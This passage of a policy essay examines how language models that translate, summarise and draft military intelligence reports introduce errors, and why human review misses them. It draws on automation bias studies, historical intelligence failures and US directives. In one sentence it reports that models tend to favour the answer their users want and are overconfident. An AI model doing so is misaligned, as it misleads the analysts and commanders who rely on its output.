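*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify airplanes, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers. This design can reveal automation bias, which is dropping a right answer because the algorithm gives a wrong one, and the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion,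 which is keeping a wrong answer out of too little trust in an algorithm that gives the right one.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial grasp of a subject overrate their understanding of it. Giving every analyst a chatbot and a one-hour course could therefore lead many who had distrusted AI to trust it too much.

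The adviser's stated competence also made a difference. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people would rely more on an adviser described as better tested, whether human or machine. In an agency, a benchmark score can serve as such a description, and it may be a poor one. Palmieri and colleagues cite a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge in which GPT-4o scored 91.25% and 30 human experts averaged 72.24%. They also cite a test built on analysts' real work, in which models had to sort reports, research threats and write them up, and no model reached a standard acceptable to analysts on report quality or on describing complex attackers. An analyst who had heard only about the first test might well stop checking a model's drafts.

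Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the airplane experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey. They compared their responses with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets showed less bias and adjusted their trust in the algorithm better. This suggests that training might produce better reviewers, which is encouraging for the officials who want to adopt models now and hold people accountable.

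The evidence that training made the difference is weak, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it did. The public took part no later than June 2023, about two years before the cadets, and many people gained experience with chatbots in between. The cadets were also volunteers who spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey, so they may not represent analysts at the end of a night shift.

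Participants in both experiments also looked at the airplane and committed to an answer before they received any advice, an advantage that many reviewers of intelligence lack. Somebody who reviews a gist usually reads the machine's version first and may never form an independent view of the call. An agency could copy the experiments' design by having linguists write their own gist of a sample of calls before they see the model's. That would take time, but it would show how often linguists change a correct gist to match the model's wrong one.

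### Why a better model can get a worse review

People tend to check a tool less carefully when it has a good record. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 gists will read the next one quickly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied.

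An invented example shows how much this could matter:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gists per 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong gists that get through | 20 | 21 |

The newer model makes less than a third as many errors, but slightly more errors reach readers. These catch rates are made up, and the real drop in vigilance may be much smaller. Still, an agency that measured only the model's error rate would record a large improvement and miss the drop in its reviewers' vigilance. It could measure that drop by adding a few gists with deliberate errors to the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch, provided that somebody removes the ones they miss before they go out.

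Telling reviewers to distrust the machine is not a good solution either, because people also cause disasters by ignoring correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite problem in two 2003 accidents, in which Patriot air defense missiles killed three people. The system's automated identification failed, and established practice was to follow the automated settings.

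### How fluent answers affect readers

Unlike the people in these experiments, commanders read a finished answer and have to decide how far to believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) studies that decision by comparing readers' confidence in answers from three language models with the models' own confidence, and both with how often the answers were right. When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence was a worse guide to accuracy than the models' confidence was. The models' confidence therefore contained information about likely mistakes that did not reach the readers.

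The researchers then chose each explanation's style according to the model's confidence, so that the wording expressed more uncertainty when confidence was lower. This narrowed the gap substantially for all three models, though readers' confidence generally remained less accurate than the model's. Readers also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this was very strong for two of the models, with Bayes factors above 100, meaning the results were over 100 times as probable if the improvement was real as if there was none. For the third model the factor was 6.48, which is moderate evidence.

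This suggests a cheap improvement, because an agency could change the wording of answers without building a better model. But by default, models hedge in ways that have little to do with their internal uncertainty, so the software would have to choose the wording from a measured confidence. Later steps would also have to preserve that wording. In the case of the ship, the chatbot's answer went through a second round of AI writing, meant to make the text look like every other report, which could have removed any "possibly".

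Researchers have studied whether machines can write intelligence reports much more than whether people can find the errors in them. Palmieri and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed covered the collection and analysis of open-source intelligence well but neglected verification, reporting and decision support. They still conclude that, on current evidence, the most defensible arrangement is for models to help collect and sort material while analysts stay responsible for verifying it. That is sensible, but the analyst in the ship case was also responsible for verification, and the literature lacks a measure of how well people do it.

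The expert analyst who edited the *SMARTBOOK* summaries mostly added material, which suggests that a professional with enough time can find many omissions. A supervisor who has to approve 50 reports by the end of a shift would probably add less.

### Why a missing fact is harder to notice than a false one

A reviewer can look up each claim in a gist, but finding omissions means going through the whole original. Suppose a linguist reviews 50 gists a day, each with three claims and each from a ten-minute call. Finding the claims in a searchable transcript might take 90 seconds per gist, or 75 minutes in all, while listening to all the calls would take more than eight hours. Under pressure, most reviewers would do the quicker check, which finds few omissions. Even a linguist who hears the whole call may not know which missing facts matter to the reader.

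Readers sometimes notice false additions. If the word "arms" appears in a report on a village where nobody has ever mentioned weapons, a reader who knows the village may ask about it. Omissions are usually harder to notice because they make the text smoother and leave no odd detail to question.

Events also tend to expose errors that exaggerate a threat more readily than errors that hide one. The false cargo led to a planned boarding, which gave officials an occasion and a strong motive to check the evidence. If the chatbot had instead left real nuclear components out of its answer, nobody would have planned a boarding or checked the report in preparation for one. The ship would have sailed on, and the analyst would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. The check that worked in this case could catch only errors that made the ship look more dangerous.

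Research on automation bias makes the same distinction. Kahn and colleagues distinguish acting on a machine's wrong advice from failing to act because the machine raised no alert. The airplane experiments mainly concern the first error, since participants always had a plane to look at and an answer to give. A reviewer who relies on a model to rank calls risks the second.

Incentives probably add to the problem. Kahn and colleagues also cite consistent findings that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the results are equally bad. An analyst whose false report sends aircraft toward a Chinese ship can expect an investigation, but one whose summary leaves out a warning may never hear about it. Over time, an agency would collect many examples of false additions and few of omissions, and could easily conclude that its models rarely leave anything out.

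### When the reviewer does not know the language

A reader who doesn't know German can check a summary against the English translation, but can't check the translation against the German call. This table shows which errors three reviewers could find, given enough time, in a report on the cousin's delivery.

| Error | Reviewer with only the report | Reviewer with the English translation | Linguist with the recording |
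|---|---|---|---|
| The summary adds "arms" | May find it odd but cannot settle it | Yes | Yes |
| The summary leaves out the cousin | No | Yes, by reading the whole translation | Yes |
| The translation has "when" for "if" | No | No | Yes, if the rest of the call settles it |
| The recognizer invents a sentence during a pause | May find it odd but cannot settle it | May find it odd but cannot settle it | Yes |
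| The cousin's rumor is false | No | No | No |

The last row needs evidence from outside the call, such as a satellite image. For the ship, that evidence could have been an inspection in port or a shipping record that the chatbot had not used.

Adding reviewers helps only if they have the material they need to notice the error. If four people each have an even chance of noticing an error, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice it about 94% of the time. If all four have only the English report, and it mistakenly uses "when" instead of "if", the chance is close to zero. Several people can therefore approve a report without any of them having checked the part that was wrong.

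An English-speaking reviewer might ask software to translate the English back into the original language, then compare the two texts. This can expose a gross mistake, but it can miss a wrong choice between two meanings of an ambiguous word. For example, "when the road opens" and "if the road opens" can both be translated into German as "wenn die Straße öffnet". If that was the original wording, the back-translation would match it almost perfectly in either case, and the reviewer would have more confidence in a translation that might be wrong. A second model's translation is a better test, but different models often fail on the same items, as *Humanity's First Exam* showed for puzzles.

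Not knowing the language may also make a reviewer more deferential. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people with low confidence in their own ability were more willing to rely on an AI system. An officer who knows no Arabic has no basis for confidence about what an Arabic speaker said. Deferring is reasonable in one sense, because the model almost certainly translates Arabic better than the officer could. But the officer's approval does not make the translation more reliable, so the agency should not count it as a check.

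A linguist's approval is much stronger evidence that a translation is accurate, but it is not a guarantee. In the Israeli "payment" case, the person verifying the translation missed the error at first.

### Whether review worked in the case of the ship

Officials who favor rapid adoption can point out that the military did not board the ship. Many people with good reasons to ask questions are involved between a report and an armed operation, and some of them did ask. The Maritime Executive takes roughly this view and treats the episode as merely a misuse of resources, because somebody caught the mistake in time. The steps before an operation exist partly because people also write false reports without AI.

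Skeptics can reply that the analyst, anyone who approved the report, and the commanders who began planning based on it all missed the error. Officials found it only after planes were in the air near a Chinese vessel during a war. If they had looked more closely a few hours later, the boarding might already have happened.

The outcome of one known case can't show how often analysts and commanders catch these errors, because the public would mostly hear about errors that somebody caught, whether reviewers catch 90% of them or 10%. Officials who catch a false report may tell a reporter, but if nobody catches it, usually nobody knows there is a story to tell. The Maritime Executive adds that CNN's sources knew of comparable earlier errors, but gives no number and does not describe how they ended.

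The press accounts of CNN's story don't explain why the officials took a closer look. If the military always traces the evidence behind a report before boarding a foreign ship, the system worked as intended, though late. If one official happened to feel uneasy or know something about the cargo, it was luck. CNN's reporting suggests luck somewhat more than routine. According to Schuler, it describes different parts of the military using different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Ornedo reports that one of CNN's sources also said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

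Some senior officers seem to share the concern. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (May 31, 2026) names Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command. His organization includes the command in Hawaii that supplied the intelligence on the manifest, but there is no public sign that the ship prompted his remarks.

Even if the closer look was routine, few reports would get one. Few military decisions are as conspicuous as boarding a Chinese ship, and the people who order it know they will have to justify it. Most intelligence reports lead to something smaller, such as a name on a watch list, a patrol on a different road or a sentence in next week's regional review. Nobody is likely to reconstruct how an analyst arrived at that sentence, and if it is wrong, the next chatbot that searches the database will find it in the standard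 format.

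## Whether machine pipelines lose more than human ones

People were putting false claims into the standard format long before chatbots existed, so officials who favor rapid adoption can fairly ask what the models would replace. The alternative to a machine that drops a "may" is tired linguists, reporting officers on deadline and analysts who already expect a certain answer. Historians and investigators have documented in detail how such people changed or delayed some important messages.

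### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. President Lyndon Johnson approved air strikes within three hours of the supposed battle, and Congress soon passed the resolution he used to expand the war in Vietnam.

Hanyok, an NSA historian, used the agency's own files in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* to show that the second Gulf of Tonkin attack never happened. NSA had supported its official version with 15 intelligence reports. Hanyok found 122 relevant reports, which showed that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on August 2.

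| Step | What people did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A Marine intercept site reads part of an order to three boats | Took *hanh quan* to mean a military operation, though it can also mean a movement or voyage | Added a target, the American ships, that the text never mentioned |
| The *Maddox* group's commander passes on the warning | Turned "possibly" into information "indicating" an imminent attack | Lost the hedge |
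| A Navy site translates the same order | Read it as being about refueling and gave it a lower priority | The better interpretation came out about two hours after the shooting stopped |
| The Marine site reports that two torpedo boats need towing | NSA did not withdraw the warning and suggested other boats instead | Lost the correction |
| NSA translates what looks like a battle report | Joined two separate messages and changed "comrades" to "ships" | Created evidence of a battle |
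| NSA summarizes the intercepts | Left out nearly 90% of them | Lost the evidence of the salvage work |

The battle report did the most damage. The Navy site had translated one message as "we sacrificed two comrades", which probably referred to casualties from August 2. In NSA's version, the North Vietnamese had lost two ships, which seemed to match the destroyer crews' claims. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs then listed five pieces of evidence for the attack, mistakenly counting this one translation as two of them.

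The people responsible were not incompetent, but fewer than ten of them staffed NSA's crisis team, they worked 12 to 16 hours a day, and some of the linguists had left language school only a year or two earlier. They weren't sure that the message was about that night's events, but the timing fitted, so they decided that it was, in what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". NSA nevertheless wrote in its third summary that the intercepts showed "irrefutably" that the North Vietnamese had fought the destroyers.

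Louis Giles, NSA's policy director, disputed part of this account in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there was no attack and found it convincing that NSA had merged two reports, but he denied that the agency had skewed or withheld intelligence. He pointed out that the doubt about "comrades" had reached Johnson, which Johnson's memoirs confirm. McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that he would have gone ahead without the intercepts, but Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the air strikes without them. Giles and Hanyok disagree about motives and consequences, but both accept that people produced a misleading translation without help from a machine.

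### Curveball, 2000–2003

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He claimed to have worked on trucks that Iraq used to make biological weapons. He was lying, so even a perfect translation would have brought a false story to Washington. But the story also came to sound much more certain as it was passed along.

The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* describes how Curveball's statements reached the CIA. German intelligence officers usually interviewed him in Arabic through a translator, though he sometimes spoke English and began to learn German. The officers wrote summaries in German. US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) officers in Munich translated these into English and summarized them again. The DIA then sent 95 reports to weapons analysts at the CIA, where artists turned his crude sketches into detailed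 drawings. The Germans refused to give the CIA the original transcripts, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The analysts therefore could not compare the English reports with what he had said.

| What Curveball said, according to German officials | What American leaders said in February 2003 |
|---|---|
| He had visited one site and knew about the others secondhand | President George W. Bush: "first-hand witnesses" had described at least seven mobile factories |
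| He had heard rumors of an accident | Secretary of State Colin Powell: an "eyewitness" was "at the site" when 12 technicians died |
| He did not know which microbes the trucks were meant to produce | Powell: the trucks could make enough in a month to kill thousands upon thousands of people |

The German officials had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, and their service had continued to back Curveball officially. The head of a British inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that incomplete German reports had misled London. Curveball had spoken only of a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs, but the British assumed that the trucks could make weapons-grade agents.

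American estimates became more certain even though Curveball had added nothing. In December 2000, analysts wrote that reporting from a single source "suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. By October 2002 they had "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons. They called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his designs were technically plausible, but readers could easily take it to mean that he was honest. They also attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources. These were Curveball, with roughly 100 reports, and three other people, with one report each. The DIA had already warned that one of those three was a fabricator, but it had not recalled his report.

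Some CIA officers doubted Curveball. A German official told one of them over lunch in 2002 that Curveball was probably a fabricator. But Curveball's claims went out in formal reports to analysts across the government, while the doubts mostly stayed in internal messages, conversations and meetings. The doubts became milder when officials wrote them down or passed them upward, and nobody told Powell about them before he presented the claims to the United Nations. A language model asked to summarize the formal reports would not necessarily have done better, because it would have had no access to the lunch conversation.

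### Two intercepts from September 10, 2001

NSA intercepted two conversations the day before the September 11 attacks. In one, according to CNN (2002), a person presumed to be from al-Qaeda said, "The match begins tomorrow." In the other, a different person said, "Tomorrow is zero hour." Nobody translated either until September 12. Buncombe (2002), in *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September*, reported that NSA had rated them "high priority" but not "top priority".

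Delay is the human failure that machines are best suited to fix. Current software could produce a rough translation of both calls within minutes, and even a bad one might have led a linguist to listen. The linguists in 2001 had not yet reached these calls, so a count of their translation errors would have left the calls out. A fair comparison between people and machines has to count unprocessed calls as losses.

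A prompt translation might not have changed anything. Hayden (2002), then NSA's director, told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that the two items gave no details of the time, place or nature of an attack. NSA had also reported more than 30 warnings that summer that something was imminent, and none had matched an attack, so two more might have looked like the rest. Hayden was defending his agency, but the number of earlier warnings supports his point. He also noted that an Afghan opposition leader had been killed on September 9, so a listener would have had to consider whether the callers were talking about that.

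Even the published English versions of the call differ. Buncombe quotes the first speaker as saying "the match is about to begin", which gives no date, while CNN's version points to September 11. A model translating the call on September 10 would have had to choose between similar phrases, and its choice could have determined whether anyone treated the call as urgent.

### The school in Minab, 2026

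On February 28, 2026, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called it the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran and wrote that most victims were children. An estimated 120 children died, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That figure excludes the adults who died.

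The Decoder's account of the cause relies on Los Angeles Times reporting. The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the people choosing targets would not see the note. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late.

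There may have been a second failure. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. PressTV is Iranian state media, so its version deserves caution. If it is accurate, connecting the databases would not have been enough, because the commanders already had a reason to check the intelligence.

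On the first day of the same campaign, Anthropic's language model Claude, as part of the Maven targeting system, suggested about 1,000 targets. The Decoder does not say that Claude suggested the school, and the failure it describes would have misled a human planner in the same way. Minab is therefore evidence about disconnected databases, not about hallucination or faulty summarization. Some targeting experts think more automation could have helped, for example by comparing each target with public maps and sending any mismatch to a person. That seems right, provided that someone has time to review them.

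### What direct comparisons have found

These cases show that people can make every kind of error described so far except inventing sentences during a silence. They don't show how often people make these errors, because historians study Tonkin and Curveball for their disastrous outcomes and don't write about the many calls that linguists translated correctly.

Caballero and Jenkins, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, suggest in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) comparing hallucinations with the errors that arise when offices in a large bureaucracy summarize information and pass it upward, which would show how much worse or better models are than the existing system. They also suggest testing how each method affects the decisions people make. The experiments on chains of models described earlier provide data for the machine side of this comparison,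 but not the human side.

The evidence on single summaries is mixed. Caballero and Jenkins cite one study in which several models summarized news articles about as well as people did, and another whose initial results suggested the same for long documents. All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests of medical summaries, which ended in March 2025, experts overgeneralized much less often than the models. Those experts wrote for a specialist medical service, probably to a higher standard than a night shift at an intelligence agency would meet. None of these studies used intercepts or the strongest models of late 2026.

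The evidence on translation is weaker. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article cites a 34% rate of failure to maintain context across multilingual translations, even for the most sophisticated models. It does not date the models or give a rate for human translators, so the figure can't be used to compare the two. The Israeli audit that found one language tool less accurate than a human officer is a more direct comparison, but the public account gives no rates or date.

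The clearest advantage of models is speed. At one Air Force hackathon, a team used a model to summarize incoming mission reports, a job that takes several people weeks by hand. Caballero and Jenkins also mention an Air Force task that a model completed in 10 minutes instead of the days it would take staff. Neither example includes an error rate for the people or the model.

Many tests cannot reveal human errors because they use human work as the answer key. Word error rate, for example, counts any difference from a human transcript as the machine's mistake. If a linguist wrote "eine Lieferung" ("a delivery") and the software correctly transcribed "keine Lieferung" ("no delivery"), the test would count an error against the software. A fairer test would have several linguists establish what was said, with unlimited time to replay the recording, and then score the ordinary work of both people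 and models against their version.

An agency could compare machine and human pipelines without running a new experiment on its staff. It could have a model gist archived recordings and compare the results with the gists linguists wrote at the time. It could then trace the same facts through the old single-source reports and analytic products to measure what the human pipeline lost at each stage. But it would need the originals, and Giles noted in 2005 that NSA's rules allowed staff to destroy raw intercepts once the final report was out. The original Vietnamese text that was translated as both "comrades" and "ships" is missing, so Hanyok could not determine which translation was right.

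### Many different mistakes or one repeated mistake

Even if people and models had the same error rate, their errors could have different consequences. Suppose a slang word appears in 100 intercepted calls, and each translator, human or machine, has a 20% chance of misunderstanding it. Either ten linguists translate ten calls each, or one model translates all 100. Assume each translator interprets the word the same way every time and the linguists' mistakes are independent.

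| | Ten linguists | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong translations | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that more than half are wrong | 0.6% | 20% |
| Chance that the translations disagree | 89% | 0% |

When translations disagree, an analyst has a reason to ask which one is right, but if they all agree, the analyst may take the agreement as confirmation. In the Gulf of Tonkin, one intercept site interpreted an order as an attack, while a Navy site interpreted the same order as refueling. If both had used the same model, they might well have sent the same wrong warning, and analysts would not have had the Navy site's translation as evidence against it.

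The table exaggerates the difference. *Humanity's First Exam* showed through repeated tries that models do not always repeat an error. People's mistakes are also not independent. Linguists may learn from the same teachers, and the analysts who trusted Curveball had all seen earlier evidence that Iraq was hiding a weapons program. Agencies can also buy different models for different offices, though models from different companies tend to fail on some of the same items.

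When a model repeats an error, an agency can fix every instance at once. If a linguist discovers that a model mistranslates a slang word, software can find every affected gist and translate those calls again overnight. Correcting ten linguists takes longer, and their old translations stay in the files unless someone reviews them. But the agency has to discover the model's error first, and it has less reason to look when the translations are consistent.

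People also make mistakes for reasons that do not apply to software. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute article, local interpreters in the Vietnam War altered translations to avoid upsetting their American employers. Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence at the time of the Tonkin case, later recalled that Johnson "did not like to deal with uncertainties", and many officials kept their doubts to themselves. A model has no job to lose and does not get tired after 15 hours. It can still favor the answer its users want, because developers train models on human preferences. Models also tend to be overconfident, whereas the Canadian analysts described earlier were mostly too cautious.

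### Asking the linguist what the speaker meant

A colleague can ask a linguist how clear the recording was, whether the speaker seemed to know what he was talking about, and how the other person reacted. Hayden told Congress that NSA's staff answer such questions thousands of times a day. Their answers can reveal doubts that the written translation left out. NSA translated one phrase as "ships" in its published version, but experts told Johnson that it could mean either two boats or two men.

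A user can ask a model the same questions, and it may give a useful answer if it has the audio. It can list other possible translations of "wenn" or *hanh quan* in seconds. But the user has to suspect a problem before asking, and the model's explanation may not reflect how it produced the original translation.

People's explanations have limits too. Officials in the Curveball case later gave conflicting accounts of who had warned whom. One CIA division chief remembered telling the agency's deputy director that the source might be a fabricator, but the deputy director did not remember the meeting. If an agency keeps a model and its exact input, instructions and output, it can check years later what the model was given and run the same version again to see whether it repeats the mistake.

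## Whether existing standards and safeguards are enough

If an analyst at an American intelligence agency cites a source that could disappear, such as a chat transcript or a phone conversation with a colleague, the agency must preserve a record of it for at least a year. The rule dates from 2015, so its drafters had chats between people in mind, but it would probably cover a chatbot's answer too. However, an analyst who uses a chatbot to find a document and then cites only the document does not have to save the answer.

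### What ICD 206 and ICD 203 require

The rule comes from ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. Analysts add a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source, with enough detail for a reader to find it. The endnote should cite "the most original source" that presents the information in a form analysts can use. An analyst who knows no German can't use a German transcript, so the endnote for the cousin's delivery would almost certainly cite the English single-source report.

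Analysts also have to describe anything about a source that affects a judgment, such as its access to the facts or a motive to deceive. They take this description from the source document and must disclose and explain any substantial change. The rule works well for the last steps of the pipeline. If the single-source report contains "his cousin had heard" and the analyst writes "a source with direct knowledge", the analyst has to justify the change. But if a model left out the mention of the cousin before the report went out, the analyst never had the correct description.

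ICD 203 requires analysts to use appropriate terms for likelihood, explain why they are uncertain, keep the underlying intelligence separate from their assumptions and judgments, and consider other plausible explanations. Every agency must run a program that evaluates its products against these standards, and ODNI reports the findings of its own reviews to Congress.

Suppose the single-source report about the cousin is correct, and a model makes one of three errors while drafting the analytic product from it. The table shows which rules would expose each error.

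| Rule | "May" becomes "will" | "If" becomes "when" | The model adds "arms" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources (ICD 203) | Possibly, because the analyst has to mention the hearsay | No | No |
| Explain the uncertainty (ICD 203) | Yes, if the analyst rereads the report to do so | Possibly, because the road is a reason for doubt | No |
| Separate evidence from judgment (ICD 203) | No | No | Yes, if the analyst looks for the evidence |
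| Cite the source (ICD 206) | Yes, if somebody opens it | Yes, if somebody opens it | Yes, if somebody opens it |

If a model made the same errors while transcribing or translating the call, every answer in the table would be "no". The single-source report itself would state that arms will arrive when the road opens. An analyst could follow every rule, including citing the report correctly and describing its source as a phone call, and only evidence from outside the report could expose the mistake.

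Neither directive was written for that earlier work. ICD 206 covers only the types of assessment that agencies have officially listed and that analysts base mostly on intelligence reports. A single-source report is raw material for such an assessment. NSA presumably has its own rules for writing these reports, and they may well protect hedges, but outsiders can't check how they apply to language models.

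ICD 206 also makes an exception for crises and military operations, when an agency can send out a product without all its sourcing and reissue it with the sources up to 30 days later. The boarding of the Chinese ship would have been over long before the 30 days were up.

### A directive on AI, and the memorandum behind it

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the intelligence community's directive on AI (ICD 505), took effect in January 2025 and covers data as well as finished products. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. They must also keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable, audit their systems and test them for unexpected changes in performance. Staff must be able to challenge and replace a model's findings.

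For the cousin's call, these rules would require a label on the machine translation and let a linguist overrule it, but no one would learn from them that "may" had become "will". Agencies can also omit the label for operational or security reasons. Most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that staff use unmodified, so it might not have covered the chatbot in the ship case. The analyst in that case also worked for a military command, not one of the 18 intelligence agencies.

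In December 2024, ODNI set a narrower open-source standard for citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI, Federal News Network reported. According to MeriTalk, the standard also covers generative AI tools. It does not cover intercepts.

It is unclear how much of ICD 505 still applies. The directive takes its minimum risk practices and its rules on impact assessments from National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which the Biden administration issued in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026. ICD 505 does not list NSM-25 among its legal authorities, and ODNI had already amended the directive under President Trump without removing the labeling rule. That rule may therefore still apply, but agencies can reasonably argue that the parts taken from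 NSM-25 do not.

ICD 203 and ICD 206 do not depend on NSM-25. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' index of directives still listed both under their 2015 dates. Later amendments to ICD 203 dealt with training and the official who hears analysts' complaints, and the directive still does not mention AI.

Trump's memorandum orders replacements for what it removed. Officials had until September 3 to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems and until October 3 to submit standard testing methods. Outsiders may never see all of this, because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex and allows officials to keep the testing methods secret.

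The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, which it defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition could cover a model that drops hedges, but only if someone requires the model to keep them. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but that passage does not mention the accuracy of translations or summaries.

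Observers disagree about the memorandum's overall direction. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance". The memorandum supports both readings, since it demands rigorous testing but also calls for using the newest models "without delay". Much will depend on what officials do when a test takes longer than the deployment schedule allows.

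### Questions from Congress and gaps in British law

The revocation became part of a dispute in Congress after CNN's story about the ship. In September 2026 Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked both men to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the ship report and the Minab strike, and to find out whether other serious failures in AI targeting had stayed secret. They also criticized the revocation of NSM-25 and the Pentagon strategy that treats governance requirements as obstacles.

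The senators wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could promise that, just as none could promise error-free work from human linguists. Their request for an investigation is more useful, because inspectors could establish what the ship's manifest listed, whether the report expressed any uncertainty, who approved it and why officials took a second look. Minab may turn out to be a poor example of an AI error, because that failure seems to have come from an outdated database.

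No reply from Hegseth or Clayton, and no inquiry by an inspector general, appears to have become public. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing in late October. Their questions covered vendor contracts, cybersecurity and the retention of AI-related documents. Retention matters because investigators can't reconstruct an error like the one about the ship if nobody kept the chatbot's input and output.

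The Pentagon also has few people to do its own checking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

In Britain, the criticism concerns the law more than internal standards. Privacy International found that intelligence agencies can get exemptions from several safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It also found serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act, the main law on interception, and considers the Act unfit for how agencies now use AI. The group wants Parliament to strengthen some safeguards and ban certain uses of AI, especially automated decision-making.

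These findings are mostly about people's rights, but they also matter for accuracy. Data protection law normally requires organizations to keep personal data accurate. If an exempt agency's mistranslation links a man to an arms delivery, he may have no way to get the record corrected. He would probably never learn of the record anyway, so having a linguist check the translation against the recorded call would help him more than a right to correction.

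### Proposals to rewrite the standards

McMahon argues for updating ICD 203. Under its first standard, analysts should already describe their "methodologies", which McMahon thinks is broad enough to include a note on how they used AI.

He deliberately limited his proposed amendment to analysts' own judgments and left out the large volume of data that machines may have processed beforehand. That keeps the rule practical, but the excluded data includes intercepts, so an analyst could comply fully while relying on a translation that no person had checked.

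Another of McMahon's ideas would help more with intercepts. He argues that a tool should offer plausible alternatives to its main answer and explain why each is weaker, as ICD 203 expects of analysts. A translation tool that did this would produce a gist with both "if" and "when" and the reason for preferring one. He also proposes that one committee imagine how analysts will use a tool and a second work out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure. The second committee might well have foreseen a chatbot's guess turning into a standard report.

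Other proposals address how analysts communicate with decision-makers. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* calls for a new way of expressing probability. Another Cipher Brief essay criticizes ICD 203 for listing relevance to the decision-maker only fifth among its nine standards. Both may be good ideas, but a better probability scale does not help if a mistranslation introduced the word "likely".

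The intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, which flies signals intelligence aircraft, have asked how to measure a model's compliance with analytic tradecraft standards. Their question appears in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. They consider a model's ability to summarize everything the intelligence community knows about a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore". But they say that identical inputs can produce different outputs, that models may invent sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way. They want a way to verify objectivity, political independence and traceability.

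Traceability is the easiest of these to measure, since a reviewer can open the cited passages and count how many support the text. Objectivity is harder to measure, but one possible test is to swap the names of two countries in a report and see whether the model's hedges change. The staff did not list the expression of uncertainty, although the paraphrasing experiments described earlier already provide a way to measure it.

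Labels are the simplest reform and already have a basis in ICD 505. Their weakness is that if models process nearly every intercept, nearly every report will carry the same label and readers will stop noticing it. A label that describes the checking would be more useful:

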